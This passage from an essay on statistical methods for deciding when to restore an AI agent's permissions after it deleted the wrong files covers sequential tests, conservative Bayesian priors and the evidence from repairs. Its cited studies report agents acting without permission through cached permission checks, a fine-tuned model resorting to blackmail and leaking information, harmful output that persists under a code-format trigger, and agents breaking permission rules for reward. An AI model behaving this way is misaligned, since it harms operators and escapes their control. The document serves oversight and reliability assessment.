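The uniform prior is another assumption, and it matters more than its neutral appearance suggests. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, recalculated the second rule for an assessor who states only how likely *p* is to be below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, or higher. Each range gets the same probability as under the uniform prior, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits those probabilities, a method known as conservative Bayesian inference. For the 46-demand requirement, the first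 test grows from 4,602 demands to 46,861, and the total with one failure grows from 9,229 to 52,320. If the top of the middle range is higher than about one in 4,600, no number of clean demands is enough after a failure, because the least favourable prior then places *p* at the top of that range, where the software would miss the requirement however long it ran cleanly.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* takes a similar precaution with AI agents.

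That November 2026 paper gives each kind of task its own failure probability and Beta posterior, and it repeats the calculation under 32 priors to show how much the choice of prior changes the result.

### Retesting until a pass

A fixed test plan doesn't work if an agent can retake the test without limit, because the agent can eventually pass by chance. An agent that fails on 1% of tasks, and whose repairs don't change that rate, will more likely than not pass a 299-trial test at least once in 14 attempts. Littlewood and Wright make the same point about the reactor software, which will eventually pass a 4,603-demand test if it keeps retaking it, whatever its failure probability.

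Drug manufacturers call this "testing into compliance". BioPharm International describes manufacturers that retested a batch until one sample met the specification, then accepted the batch on that result. The practice became a major issue after a 1993 lawsuit between the US government and Barr Laboratories. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *New FDA guidance for out-of-specification test results* (2006), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote its guidance partly to stop the practice. The current version, the FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), explains that manufacturers must investigate every failed result and keep a written record, even if they reject the batch. They may attribute a failure to the laboratory only after an investigation clearly establishes a laboratory error. A company could treat its agent's failures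 the same way and remove one from the record only after showing that the checker was wrong.

Keeping the failures in the total helps a great deal against agents whose failure rate is well above the tolerance. An agent that fails on 2% of tasks will eventually pass if every test starts afresh. If the company instead raises the required total after each failure, from 299 tasks to 473, then 628 and so on, that agent has about a 0.3% chance of ever passing.

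The protection is weaker for an agent exactly at the limit. It has a 5% chance of passing at 299 trials. Letting it continue to 473 trials after one failure raises its overall chance to 7.6%, and letting it continue to 628 after two raises it to 9.3%. Tal and colleagues recommend a similar plan, in which software passes as soon as it reaches any of the successive totals. They say the plan keeps the chance of passing bad software within 5%, but in their simulation, software exactly at the limit passed in 11 of 100 test histories. Each total keeps that chance to 5% if testers planned a test of that length from the start, but the overall chance is higher when the software can pass at any of the totals.

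A Bayesian who trusts the uniform prior can ignore this problem, because the posterior depends on the results and not on why testing stopped. But a company that wants to limit how often bad agents pass, without relying on a prior, needs a different kind of test.

### Tests that allow for repeated looks

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced a test that allows a decision after every trial. The tester chooses one failure probability for a good agent and another for an unacceptable one, then keeps a running product that starts at 1. After each trial, the tester multiplies the product by the probability of that result for a good agent divided by its probability for an unacceptable one.

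The company might call an agent good if it fails once in 1,000 tasks and unacceptable if it fails once in 100. Each clean trial then multiplies the total by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. With a 5% chance of error in each direction, the agent passes when the total reaches 19 and fails when it drops to 1/19. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks would finish after around 400 trials on average, while a fixed-length plan with the same error limits needs 628.

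The company can also drop the lower limit, raise the pass mark to 20 and run the test for as long as it likes. The table shows how this works for an agent that fails on trial 101.

| Point in the test | Running total |
|---|---|
| Start | 1 |
| After 100 clean trials | 2.47 |
| After a failure on trial 101 | 0.25 |
| After 300 further clean trials | 3.73 |
| After 486 further clean trials | 20.1 (pass) |

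This agent passes after 587 trials, while one with no failures passes after 332. The fixed plans need 473 and 299 trials, respectively. The extra trials make it possible to look at the results, and stop, at any time.

The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality. If the agent fails on at least 1% of tasks, the chance that its total *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The total behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1. For an agent exactly at the limit, the average multiplier is 0.99 × 1.009 + 0.01 × 0.1, which is 1, so the game is fair, and for a worse agent it is a losing game. If more than one in 20 gamblers could reach 20 and stop there, they would average more than the 1 they started with, which is impossible in a game that is at best fair. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys a family of such methods,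 including confidence sequences, which are upper and lower bounds that remain valid whenever the tester stops.

The argument doesn't require independent trials. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that the argument restricts only the average result of the next trial, given everything before it. The argument therefore also covers a series of repaired agents. If every version fails on at least 1% of tasks, the chance that any of them passes is still at most 5%.

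The guarantee is weaker if a good version comes before a bad one, because the bad version inherits a high total. The company could prevent this by reducing any total above 1 to 1 after a repair and leaving lower totals unchanged. For example, an agent that failed after 298 clean trials would have a total of 1.48, so its repaired version would start from 1 and need 332 clean trials.

The test also depends on the failure rate the company chooses to represent a good agent. An agent that fails once in 200 tasks is within the tolerance, but its total tends to shrink because the company bet on a rate of one in 1,000. That agent therefore has only about a 51% chance of ever passing. Spreading the bet evenly over all failure probabilities below 1% reduces this problem but raises the number of clean trials required from 332 to 449.

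A pass remains valid in this framework even if the total later falls. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) explains that the inequality applies to the highest value the total has reached. The company therefore needs a separate rule for withdrawing the permission again.

### Sequential tests on AI systems

These methods appeal to AI developers mainly because they save money. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a ten-point drop in an agent's success rate takes about 100 trials per scenario. With 50 scenarios and $5 to $15 per trial, one check of a changed agent would cost $25,000 to $75,000. In experiments with five models and three scenarios, Wald's test reduced the number of trials by 78%. The framework also allows an "inconclusive" verdict, which would suit a company that has seen no new failure but has run too few trials to restore a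 permission.

Bhardwaj and colleagues evaluated a test that stays valid even when results are checked repeatedly. With the error limit set at 5%, the test wrongly certified a system at most 4.71% of the time at every bet size they tried.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, studied a coding model that wrote ten successive programs for each task. After each program, the system received the results of 30 tests and decided whether to release it, while 70 hidden tests determined whether the program was correct. On 30 tasks that the model never solved, a rule based on the model's confidence released a wrong program 77% of the time, and a rule that waited for stable scores released one 23% of the time. Cho and Sun's own rule compares each score with the scores of earlier wrong programs and keeps a running total of the evidence. Set to allow a 10% error rate, it released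 nothing on those 30 tasks and released a program on 77% of the 148 tasks the model could solve.

In one of the paper's examples, a pattern-matching task, all ten of the model's programs were wrong, yet each passed 97% of the visible tests. The running total rose to 5.5, short of the 10 needed for release, but it was growing by about 18% with each attempt and at that rate would have passed 10 on the fourteenth. The paper presents this as a safe refusal, but it was the ten-attempt limit that kept a wrong program from being released. Repeating a flawed check doesn't make it more informative, and a running total is valid only if each new result is weighted correctly.

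*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) considers auditors who choose each test case based on earlier results. Such an auditor can sometimes reach a sound conclusion from as few as 20 cases. A pass shows only that the auditor's strategy did not find a weak spot, and a stronger conclusion requires an auditor who would have found one if it existed. The same limit applies to the company's testers if they look for tasks that might make the agent delete files. Such tests can reveal a failure quickly, but they don't estimate how likely the agent is to fail in ordinary work.

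### Many permissions at once

Testing many permissions raises the chance of at least one wrong release, just as retesting a single permission does. In Taneja and Weber's example, a company tests 100 permissions at 95% confidence each, and the agent is exactly at the tolerance for all of them. The chance of at least one wrong release is 99.4%. If the agent were at the tolerance for only ten and much better for the rest, the chance of wrongly releasing at least one of those ten would be 40%.

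As with repaired agents, the share of restored permissions that are unsafe depends on how many were unsafe to begin with. Suppose 80 of 100 permissions are safe, with the agent failing once in 1,000 tasks under each, and the other 20 are unsafe, with the agent failing once in 100. The 299-trial test would restore about 59 of the safe permissions and one of the unsafe ones. If only five were safe and 95 were unsafe, it would restore about four safe permissions and five unsafe ones, so more than half of the restored permissions would be unsafe even though every test met its 95% standard.

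To keep the chance of any wrong release below 5%, the company can divide the 5% among the 100 decisions. Each test then runs at 99.95% confidence and needs 757 clean trials, for a total of 75,700 instead of 29,900. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks would pass each longer test only 47% of the time, down from 74%. The extra trials and failed tests are hard to justify where a mistake is easy to undo, so the company might reasonably reserve the stricter standard for the few permissions where it isn't, and accept an occasional wrong release for the rest.

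When each permission is tested separately, the company must also decide whether a failure under one should count against the others. Taneja and Weber prefer to keep a separate record for each kind of action on each resource, although they note that pooling the records would reduce the number of approvals required. Pooling clean trials is risky, because an agent that edits documentation well may still delete the wrong folder. The case for sharing failures is better. Bhardwaj and colleagues had two copies of one model work in sequence on the same tasks, and when either copy failed, both failed 90% of the time. Part of that overlap may come from the shared tasks, but using a different model in the second position reduced it significantly. If an agent misjudges which files it may delete, the same model may well misjudge which database rows it may delete, so the company should also check the database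 permission before leaving it in place.

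## Counting evidence about the cause and the repair

The rules so far don't account for what the engineers know about the failure. Under them, a company whose engineers have found the faulty instruction needs as many clean trials as one whose engineers changed something at random. A prior can include this knowledge by reflecting the diagnosed cause, the kind of repair, and how often similar repairs have worked.

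### Two hypotheses about the repair

Suppose the modified agent fails on 0.1% of tasks if the repair worked and on 5% if it didn't. The calculation is easiest with odds, meaning the probability that the repair worked divided by the probability that it didn't. Each clean trial multiplies the odds by 0.999/0.95, or about 1.05. To be 99% sure of the repair, the company needs odds of 99 to 1. From even odds, that takes

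*n* = ln 99 / ln(0.999/0.95) = 91.4,

or 92 clean trials. The table gives the number for other priors and for rarer remaining faults.

| Failure rate if the repair didn't work | Prior belief in the repair: 90% | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48 | 92 | 136 |
| 1% | 265 | 508 | 751 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,146 | 1,693 |

A sceptic who starts with 10% confidence instead of 50% needs only 44 more trials in the first row, but if the remaining fault is ten times rarer, the number of trials rises more than twelvefold. The prior affects the count only through its logarithm, while the count is roughly inversely proportional to the gap between the two failure rates. The engineers should therefore shift time from debating their confidence to estimating how rare a surviving fault could be.

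The company would accept an agent that fails on 0.5% of tasks, so it does not need to run 1,146 trials to rule out that failure rate. The last row matters for permissions with a lower tolerance for failure, such as deleting database records.

A failure during the retest multiplies the odds by 0.001/0.05, or 1/50, which cancels about 78 clean trials in the first row.

The 92 trials are far fewer than the 299 in the fixed plan, even though the company now wants to be 99% sure. Fewer trials are enough because the company assumes that the agent's failure rate is either 0.1% or 5%. An agent that fails on 2% of tasks has neither rate, but it has a 16% chance of passing all 92 trials, and the company would then be 99% sure that it had been repaired.

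### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the least favourable prior that fits an assessor's stated beliefs, avoids that assumption. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied it to self-driving cars. Writing *X* for the unknown failure probability, they start from one partial belief and one limit:

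Pr(*X* ≤ *ε*) = *θ* and *X* ≥ *p<sub>l</sub>*.

Here *ε* is the engineering goal, a failure probability well below the tolerance, and *θ* is the assessor's confidence that the system meets it. The lower bound *p<sub>l</sub>* is the lowest failure probability that any such system could achieve. For example, a car with perfect software could still have a fatal tyre failure.

Infinitely many priors fit these statements, but the least favourable one has only two points. The assessor has to place a probability of *θ* at or below the goal and the remaining 1 − *θ* above it. After a clean run, confidence in the system is lowest if the good part of the prior made that run as unlikely as possible and the bad part made it as likely as possible. The chance of a clean run falls as *X* rises, so the good part belongs at *ε*, the top of its range, and the bad part just above the tolerance *p*<sub>0</sub>.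 Moving probability from anywhere else to these two points can only lower the confidence. After *n* clean trials, the confidence that the system meets the tolerance is therefore at least

*θ*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup>].

This repeats the two-hypothesis calculation, but with the faulty agent's failure rate just above the tolerance. Suppose the company sets the goal at one failure in 1,000 tasks and wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is within its 1% tolerance. It needs 83 clean trials if *θ*, its prior confidence in the repair, is 90%, 326 if *θ* is 50% and 569 if *θ* is 10%. The fixed plan needs 299, so using prior knowledge shortens the test only if *θ* is at least 56%.

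For the cars, Zhao and colleagues set the tolerance at the fatality rate of human drivers in the United States, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. The goal was a car 100 times safer. A RAND Corporation study had found, using the standard method, that 275 million miles without a fatality would show at 95% confidence that a car was as safe as a human driver. The conservative method requires 69 million miles if the assessor is 90% confident before testing that the car meets the goal, and 476 million if the assessor is 10% confident.

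Before a car has driven on public roads, 90% confidence that it is 100 times safer than a human driver is a strong belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety system that stops the car, is separate from the machine learning, and can be verified by conventional engineering methods. For the company's agent, the nearest equivalent is a deny rule enforced outside the model. A change to the agent's instructions would justify much less confidence.

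Testing also can't show that a system is better than its engineering goal, however long it runs without failure, because the stated beliefs give no reason to favour any failure probability below *ε* over *ε* itself.

### When the tests include a failure

The lower bound *p<sub>l</sub>* matters after a failure. A nearly perfect system would hardly ever fail, so the least favourable prior now moves the good part down to *p<sub>l</sub>*, where the observed failure is least likely. If *p<sub>l</sub>* were zero, a single failure would permanently reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero.

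Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated the effect for cars with 43 fatalities, about the number expected over 5 billion miles from a car 20% safer than a human driver. To support that claim at 95% confidence, the standard method needs 5 billion miles and a uniform prior needs 6.4 billion. The conservative method needs 79 billion, 10 to 20 times more than the other methods, even with 90% prior confidence in the goal. Strong prior confidence therefore greatly reduces the testing needed when there are no failures, but greatly increases it after a failure.

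The same happens at the company's scale. Suppose its engineers are 90% confident in the goal and think no agent could fail less often than once in 100,000 tasks. If the retest includes one failure, the required total rises from 83 trials to 764, compared with 473 under the exact binomial plan. If they lower that limit to one in a million, the total rises to 992. The more optimistic assumption about the best possible agent lengthens the test because a failure is stronger evidence against an agent that was supposed to be better.

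### Replacements that are probably no worse

A repair produces a new version, and the company may want to count some of the old version's clean record. The 2020 paper handles this with a prior over two unknowns, the old version's failure probability *X* and the new version's *Y*. The additional belief is

Pr(*Y* ≤ *X*) = *φ*,

where *φ* is the confidence that the new version is no worse.

Suppose the old car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, just enough to show that it is as safe as a human driver. If the new version is certainly no worse, it needs no further miles. It needs 19 million if *φ* is 99%, and 170 million if *φ* is 80%, which is more than the old version needed.

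In the least favourable case, the old version is almost perfect and the new one is just worse than the tolerance. The old version's clean miles fit this case very well, so they can't remove the doubt about the new version. Beyond a certain point, more clean miles for the old version increase how many the new one needs. An assessor might prefer to discard the old record and start again. Zhao and colleagues reply that ignoring relevant knowledge may be unwise. They add that starting again would need only 69 million miles because that calculation assumes 90% confidence that the new version meets its engineering goal. The two-variable calculation assumes that confidence only for the old version.

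These results apply to an old version with a clean record, but the company's agent deleted the wrong files. Showing that the modified agent is no worse at deletion would therefore give little reason to trust it with that task. The method is more useful for permissions that the agent hasn't misused. Suppose the agent had completed 83 documentation tasks without failure before engineers rewrote its instructions. With the same goal and tolerance as before, the modified agent needs no further documentation trials if the engineers are certain that the rewrite did no harm there, 24 if they are 99% sure, and 218 if they are 80% sure.

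*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case chance that the new system fails on its next demand is 11%, because the remaining doubt allows for a system that always fails. Ten tests without a failure reduce this to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to 0.104%. No number of tests brings it below 0.1%, because the assessor has not stated any belief that the old system was better than that.

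They also warn against using the distribution for the old system's failure probability as the prior for the new one. This is optimistic even if the new system is certainly no worse, because the improvement may have removed only the worst possibilities, which testing would have exposed quickly, and left mediocre ones that can survive a long test. In one example, the old system's expected failure rate is about one in 1,000, and the replacement handles 100,000 demands without failing. Reusing the old distribution then gives a failure chance of about one in 112,000 on the next demand, while the worst case is about one in 38,000.

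Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, distinguish several kinds of evidence that could justify a high value of *φ*. If engineers remove a known fault, the new version is probably better, but fixes sometimes introduce new faults, so confidence should be no higher than the history of similar fixes allows. Adding an independent safety monitor gives stronger grounds for confidence, because if the monitor can only stop unsafe actions, the new system can fail only in cases where the old one would have failed too. Even then, the assessor should allow for the rare cases in which an added safety device has made a system less safe.

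### Finding the cause of an agent's failure

For AI agents, the first difficulty is knowing whether a repair had any effect. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran three multi-agent systems on 200 web tasks and collected 536 failures. When they reran the failed tasks without changing anything, the same failure recurred only 68% of the time. If engineers modify an agent and it doesn't delete the folder on the next attempt, the modification may not be the reason.

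Luan and colleagues also built a tool that replays the recorded run up to a chosen step and then lets the agent continue live. This raised the failure's recurrence rate to 81%. The company could use the same method to return its modified agent to the moment before the deletion. If the unmodified agent repeats the failure on 81% of replays, an agent with an ineffective repair would produce three clean replays in a row less than 1% of the time. Three clean replays can therefore provide strong evidence that the repair works in that exact situation, which ordinary trials might hardly ever reach. They provide much less evidence about similar situations.

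A diagnosis can also be wrong. Three trained annotators all chose the same step as the source of the failure in 74% of cases. Intervening at a suspicious step repaired 20% of the failures, compared with at most 7% for methods that reran the whole task up to three times. These were mostly ordinary failures to complete a web task, so the rates may differ for safety failures. But they give an engineer little reason to be 90% sure of a repair just because the cause seems clear.

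More precise feedback can help. The 2026 paper *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* describes an experiment in which a program detected errors, returned the agent to an earlier step and told it where the error was. It reports that task success rose from 52% to 73% over 120 runs. The repair broke no correct runs, but the checks never flagged a correct run, so the repair wasn't tested on one. Retrying didn't help when a tool was at fault, because the tool returned the same bad result.

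The company also needs to look at past repairs of real defects. *EvoUndo* (2026) studied agents that rewrite their own supporting software and need a working way to undo each change. One repair method was highly effective on defects the researchers had constructed but fixed none of 197 defects that arose naturally. After the researchers extended the range of repairs the method could express, it fixed 180 of them. The success rate on constructed defects could therefore have been badly misleading about real ones.

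### Changes to instructions and software

The quickest repair is often a new instruction or filter aimed at the behaviour that failed. Such repairs can be too narrow, too broad or both. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested how well coding agents repair security faults in software that acts on a language model's output. Depending on the agent, 27% to 44% of the failed repairs passed the ordinary regression tests but left the fault open. One patch that blocked dangerous database keywords also rejected harmless queries containing the word "attach". Another made web content safe in the usual code path but missed messages that took a different path.

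The company's engineers could easily make the same mistakes. If they block the usual delete command, the agent might remove files with a short script instead, and it might no longer be able to clear out old build files at all.

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tests for both problems. The researchers collected 400 cases in which a model had given harmful help, and for each one generated 19 variants of the harmful request and ten harmless requests with similar wording or structure. They tried four methods that alter a model's internal signals while it runs. Some blocked the harmful variants well but also made the model refuse many of the harmless requests, while its scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. The company could similarly write variants of the task that went wrong, along with tasks in which deleting the files is correct.

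Another approach is to add a small learned prefix to the model's input. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) reports that such prefixes greatly reduced toxic, biased and harmful output while keeping the text fluent. It leaves open whether the prefixes still work against attackers who adapt to them.

### Retraining

Retraining can produce repairs that work beyond the cases used to develop them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods for ten kinds of failure, including deception and following instructions hidden in data. For all ten, the best method improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models. The best methods also reduced nearly all the failures in longer simulated conversations. But methods developed against only one benchmark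 didn't generalise. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also warn that mitigating one failure can worsen another, and they did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) is closer to the company's case, because it trained agents on tasks where breaking a rule about permissions could earn a higher reward. When given feedback on safety as well as success, the agents learned to respect the rules, including in new tasks, with new wording and under different scopes of permission. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) found that small trained add-ons could stop agents from repeating mistakes while preserving their existing abilities. The add-ons also helped with unfamiliar kinds of task, but the reported results measure task success, not safety.

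Other experiments show that retraining can leave a fault in place. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, and the harmful answers to standard questions almost disappeared. When the prompt asked for an answer formatted as code, like the original training data, 0.41% of answers were still harmful, about ten times the rate on standard questions. This is an example of the rare remaining fault in the last row of the earlier table. Even testers who knew about the code format would need about 730 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

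The fault was much more common when a single round of training mixed good and bad examples. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions but to 22% of questions in the code format. Testers would have learned almost nothing about the harmful answers in the code format from a clean result on the standard questions.

Retraining can also introduce a new problem. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) trained a Llama model on examples of tool use and tested whether it would leak information or resort to blackmail. Training on harmless examples alone raised the rate of such behaviour to 15.5%. Removing harmful actions from a worse set of examples didn't meaningfully help. The effect appeared only in specific settings, so a company might miss it when retesting file deletion.

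### Added safeguards

A safeguard outside the model should be easier to justify, since it can block an action without relying on the model to avoid it. *RAIL Guard* (2026) tested safeguards on agents' tool calls. The share of safe outcomes rose from 89.4% to 92.9%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. The safeguards removed about a third of the unsafe outcomes, which is useful but much smaller than a reduction from 5% to 0.1%. In the same experiments, improvements in the safety of a model's text did not carry over to its tool calls.

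In the 31 cases where an agent revised its plan after safety feedback, it never replaced the blocked action with another unsafe one. By the exact binomial bound, the true rate could still be as high as 9%, so the company should test what its agent does after a deny rule blocks one of its actions.

### When agents repair themselves

Some agents now revise their own software, so researchers can observe many repairs in succession. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a study of language models repeatedly editing programs that check permissions. A common way to make these programs faster was to store the result of a permission check and reuse it, which passed every initial test. The researchers then added a rule that let someone withdraw a permission further up the chain, and programs that relied on stored results continued to act without permission.

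In 22 of 48 histories, the system kept selecting the same unsafe program, even though a correct one was available, because it ranked programs by their old test scores. When the researchers updated the scores, all 48 histories ended with a program that passed the expanded tests, although three of those programs still acted without permission on independently written tests.

Finding a fault also didn't always stop the faulty program from running. One rule kept the current program in use if it and all the proposed repairs failed the tests. Restoring the original correct program ended the unsafe behaviour while the search for a repair continued. The company has already done something similar by requiring approval for every command.

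The starting point for a repair also made a large difference. The researchers had models try to repair 42 faulty programs over six rounds. When the models edited the faulty program, 14 of the 42 cases were still unsafe at the end, compared with only one when they started from the original correct program. The exact rates won't apply everywhere, because stronger models left fewer failures and the tasks were controlled tests with reliable checks. But the company still has a reason to ask whether its engineers patched the agent that failed or went back to an earlier version that worked.

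### Choosing a prior to get the answer

One objection is that engineers who want the permission back can choose a prior that gives it to them. If they say they are 50% confident in the repair, the company needs 326 clean trials. At 90% it needs 83, and at 96% it needs none, because the prior already exceeds the required 95%.

Salako and colleagues show that similar-sounding claims of improvement can lead to quite different test lengths, and they call picking the most favourable claim "an unethical and dangerous practice". They say assessors should state only what the evidence supports and let the calculation assume the worst about everything else. This prevents a convenient prior from adding beliefs that nobody holds. It can't prevent someone from overstating *θ*, so the company should have someone other than the engineers set that figure before the trials begin.

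The worst case also depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues point out that the least favourable prior for confidence in a failure limit differs from the one for the chance of a failure-free period. Using the wrong one makes the result too optimistic. Before doing the calculation, the company therefore has to decide whether it wants confidence in its 1% limit or a good chance of a week without failures.

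Another way to limit the influence of a single prior is to try many, as *More Agents, More Reliable?* does with 32. But 32 priors may not include the worst case, and the resulting range of failure rates leaves out the uncertainty from running a limited number of trials.

The company's best defence is to base *θ* on its record of similar repairs and to treat that record cautiously. Suppose nine of the last ten repairs worked. Using the observed success rate gives a *θ* of 90% and a test of 83 trials. But because ten repairs are a small sample, the 95% lower bound on the success rate is only 61%. Using that bound, the company needs 278 trials, hardly fewer than the 299 it would need without any prior. To justify 83 trials using the lower bound, it would need a record of 29 similar repairs that all worked.

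Each of those repairs would also have to meet the engineering goal of one failure in 1,000 tasks, and showing that at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 tasks without a failure. Few companies are likely to have such a record for their agents, and a company without one has little reason to run fewer than 299 trials.

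## Withholding some authority whatever the record

Under all the rules so far, the company restores a permission after a set number of clean trials. But if misuse of a permission would be rare, severe and impossible to undo, the company could not run enough clean trials to justify restoring it. A company may reasonably decide never to restore such a permission, however well the agent performs.

### Three million clean trials

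Suppose the company's agent could also delete customer databases, and permanently losing one would ruin the company. The company might then tolerate a failure on at most one task in a million. The zero-failure formula gives 2,995,731 clean trials at 95% confidence, which would take 576 years at 100 tasks a week.

Running many copies of the agent in sandboxes would be faster, but at $5 to $15 per trial, the range *AgentAssay* assumes, the test would cost $15 million to $45 million. As with the shorter plan, the agent would also have to fail about 28 times less often than the standard allows to have a 90% chance of passing. If the checker detects only half of all failures, three million clean trials support a limit no tighter than two failures in a million.

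### What a clean period predicts

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss a requirement that critical systems on civil aircraft cause fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, so the requirement is less extreme than it sounds.

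They ask what a tester can conclude after software has run for a time *t*<sub>0</sub> without failing. Suppose that failures occur at a constant rate and that the tester starts with no idea what the rate is. The chance that the software runs for a further time *t* without failing is then

*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*).

| Further period, compared with the clean period | Chance of no failure |
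|---|---|
| One tenth as long | 91% |
| Equally long | 50% |
| Ten times as long | 9% |
| 100 times as long | 1% |

A clean period therefore gives only an even chance that the next period of the same length will also be clean. A tester must already have seen a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of a billion more. The predictive rule for trials gives nearly the same answer. After 299 clean trials, the chance that the next 300 tasks will all be clean is 50%.

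The obvious objection is that testers are rarely so ignorant. Littlewood and Strigini allow for this with a formula in which *a* and *b* describe the tester's prior:

((*b* + *t*<sub>0</sub>) / (*b* + *t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*))<sup>*a*</sup>.

If *a* is 1 and a tester who has seen 1,000 clean hours wants an even chance of a million more, the formula requires *b* to be 999,000. This means the tester must have believed before the test began that there was an even chance of 999,000 clean hours, so the test raised that figure by only 1,000 hours.

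Such a strong belief would have to come from other sources, which Littlewood and Strigini find too weak. A development method that has succeeded on ten products in a row still has a one-in-12 chance of failing on the next, by the same calculation used earlier for ten clean runs. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the software, which the real software and its surroundings may not match. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

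Finding and fixing faults one at a time also becomes less productive as testing continues. In the tests of one command-and-control system, the expected time to the next failure was 289 units of running time after 40 failures, and testing had taken about 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the expected time was 1,054 units, and testing had taken about 70 times that long. Faults that often cause failures show up early and engineers remove them, so the ones that remain seldom cause failures. In Adams's 1984 data, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Some large systems eventually reach a point where the next fix is as likely to make them worse as better.

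Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli (1993), came to the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They found that showing such reliability statistically takes an impractical amount of testing, and that models of how software improves through repair don't avoid the problem. They also rejected the popular shortcut of running several separately written programs and assuming that they fail independently. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 tasks, and their failures are independent, both fail together only once in a million. But Butler and Finelli point out that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low rates. Checking it directly would mean running both programs together about three million times, which is the test the shortcut was supposed to replace. A company that has a second agent check the first faces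 the same difficulty, especially if both use the same model.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini also think accurate predictions are often possible for modest targets. Their pessimism about measurement applies to limits thousands of times lower than the company's 1% limit for shell commands, so it is no reason to give up on that limit.

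### From one action to many

A low failure rate per action can still make a failure nearly certain over time. If an agent fails on 0.5% of actions, its chance of at least one failure in 1,000 actions is

1 − 0.995<sup>1,000</sup> = 99.3%.

That agent would be twice as good as the company requires for shell commands. A failure every few weeks may be acceptable there because people can restore the files. But if an agent's first failure with a permission could ruin the company, the chance that it ever fails matters much more than how often it fails.

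The same is true of much rarer failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a model that answers a million queries a day with a one-in-a-million chance of harm in each answer, and so produces one harmful answer a day on average.

The company can calculate how much evidence it needs from the total risk it will accept. If it wants at most a 1% chance of losing a database in any year, a whole year's work counts as one trial with a tolerance of 1%, so the company needs 299 clean years. In general, keeping the risk over a period of use to 1% takes about 300 times as many clean trials as there will be actions in that period, and an agent can't build up a record that long at one company.

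A supplier with 299 customers could collect 299 clean years in a single year if the customers all did similar work. People know that very reliable products exist because of records from many copies. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. But the supplier gets this evidence only after customers have taken the risk. If each customer had a 1% chance of disaster per year, the supplier would have a 95% chance of at least one disaster among its 299 customers in that year.

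### When an agent keeps its progress

Some harms require several steps, such as finding a password, using it to reach the backups, deleting them and then deleting the database. The risk grows faster with repeated attempts if a failed attempt doesn't erase progress on earlier steps. In the earlier example from *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, ten failed attempts at each of four stages supported a 1% risk limit for 169 further attempts if failure erased that progress, but for only ten if it didn't.

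If the agent had the same success probability *p* at every stage, it would fail all 40 attempts with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>40</sup>. The 40 failures therefore rule out, at 97.5% confidence, any *p* above 1 − 0.025<sup>1/40</sup>, or 8.8%.

If every failure erases all progress, the agent needs four successes in a row. Among *B* attempts, such a run can end at *B* − 3 points, and the chance of one ending at any given point is 0.088<sup>4</sup>, or about 6 in 100,000. The chance of at least one such run is therefore at most (*B* − 3) × 0.00006, which stays below 1% through 169 attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues extended this limit to 185 attempts with a computer-assisted calculation.

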